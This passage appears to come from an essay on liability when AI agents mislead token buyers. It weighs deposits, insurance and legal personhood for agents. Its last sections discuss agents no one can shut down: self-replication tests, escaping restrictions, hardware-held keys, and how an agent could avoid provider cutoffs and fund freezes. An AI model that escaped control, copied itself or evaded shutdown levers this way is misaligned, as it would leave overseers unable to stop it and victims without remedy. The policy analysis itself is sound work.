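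Insurance also mainly covers accidents. California, for example, doesn't let insurers cover a policyholder's willful wrongdoing. If the operator had planned a pump and dump, the buyers might again recover only $1.5 million, unless the law required the insurer to pay them first and then seek repayment from the operator.

A deposit doesn't have this problem, because the money is there whatever the operator intended. It also raises the cost of abandoning an agent with a bad record and starting again, provided that nobody can withdraw the money until buyers have had time to complain. But somebody has to decide when the operator forfeits the deposit. A program can check whether a payment arrived but can't reliably decide whether a post was misleading, so the scheme would need an arbitrator whom both sides accept.

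A deposit held in tokens the agent promotes will lose value just when buyers need it. After an 80% fall, a $500,000 deposit would be worth $100,000. A deposit large enough to deter someone planning to make millions would also keep out harmless hobbyists.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a loss. What buyers paid, minus what they received or could still receive, is a better measure than the fall in a coin's market capitalization, because most holders never paid the peak price. In a pool without fees, that money went to other traders, so early sellers may have more to give back than the operator. Most of them probably did nothing wrong, but a seller who knew that the claim was false is a better target for liability than an operator who believed it.

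### Making the agent a legal person

A more radical proposal is to let the agent itself own property, owe duties and be sued. Companies already have this status without having minds, and buyers who sue a company don't have to identify the employee at fault. An agent with legal personality could hold its own deposit and insurance, which buyers could claim against even if the operator was anonymous.

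Legal duties for agents might also make it easier to sue the people behind them. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong because the employee broke a duty. An AI agent with no duties can't break one, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* uses this point to argue for giving agents real duties instead of pretending that a human performed their acts. Such duties could also extend control-person liability to the people who control agents, since it requires the controlled party to be liable as well. This argument doesn't require full personhood, because an agent could have duties without the right to own anything.

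*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal personhood for AI agents is unnecessary because attributing their acts to people achieves the practical purpose that personhood is meant to serve. It treats an agent's legal status as a separate question from whose conduct its acts are, and lists factors for deciding when to treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

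The most serious objection is that personhood could shield the people who profit from liability. Suppose the agent in the example were a legal person with $500,000 and its operator weren't liable for what it did. Buyers would recover 5% of their losses instead of 15%, and the operator would keep the $1 million along with any profits it had already withdrawn. The Senate committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy about people and companies that have profited from developing AI.

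An operator can already get some of this protection by forming a company, but a company has directors whom a court can question. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan stresses this difference in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents act without any identifiable human in that role. If such an agent had legal status, plaintiffs could name it in a lawsuit, but nobody would be there to answer questions or carry out the court's orders.

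If legislators gave AI agents legal personhood, they could require a named human representative and a minimum deposit, and keep the operator liable for whatever the agent couldn't pay. The agent would then closely resemble an ordinary company with strict rules, and it's unclear what personhood would add.

### Agents that nobody can stop

All of these rules work only if there is somebody to hold liable. Allen and colleagues, many of whom belong to the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, describe "unstoppable autonomous agents", which no one can shut down and for which there may be nobody to hold liable. These agents may also have crypto wallets and social media accounts. Someone might launch one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere.

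In tests, existing models could make a working copy of themselves on the same machine. They could also do many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, such as renting servers, but they couldn't complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Newer models may do better.

Deliberate launches are already feasible. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that an agent can create and keep its private key in a protected part of a computer chip, where even the person who launched it can't extract the key or sign in its place. On Spore.fun, which opened in 2024, AI agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, launch tokens to pay for their computing, and produce successor agents. Responsibility is spread among the model's provider, the chip's manufacturer, the computing network and the token holders, none of whom can see inside the agent or stop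 it.

Claims that an agent is unstoppable should be checked, because its operator may still be able to stop it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on Solana whose developer permanently gave up the power to change its on-chain programs on 2 August 2026. The agent still needs Solana to keep running and money in its wallet. It also needs a computer that produces certain proofs and a signed report on its surroundings at every step, both of which its operator controls. The operator can therefore stop the agent but cannot rewrite its rules, and a court could treat them like any other operator who left an agent running.

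If nobody can correct or shut down an agent, a court can judge only the decision to launch it. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court could ask whether it was reasonable to release an agent that could promote tokens and had no off switch. AB 316 would prevent the person who launched it from arguing in defense that it acted autonomously. That person might still argue that they couldn't have foreseen a particular post three years later, but this argument is weak because they chose to give up any way of correcting the agent.

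Even a well-designed liability rule can't make the person held liable pay if they are anonymous, dead or penniless. Allen and colleagues note that financial regulation mostly applies where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, and an agent that pays other agents directly may never make that exchange. If no human directs its transactions, it is unclear whom regulators could act against.

Companies that keep such an agent running could still intervene. A model's provider could cut off the agent's access, a social network could close its account, and some stablecoin issuers could freeze its funds. A law could require them to act once they received convincing evidence of harm. An agent that ran its own copy of a model and held only SOL would avoid the first and third of these measures. Buyers could then collect only from a deposit that somebody had locked up before the launch. A person who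 wanted to avoid liability would have no reason to provide one unless an exchange or platform required it before dealing with the agent.
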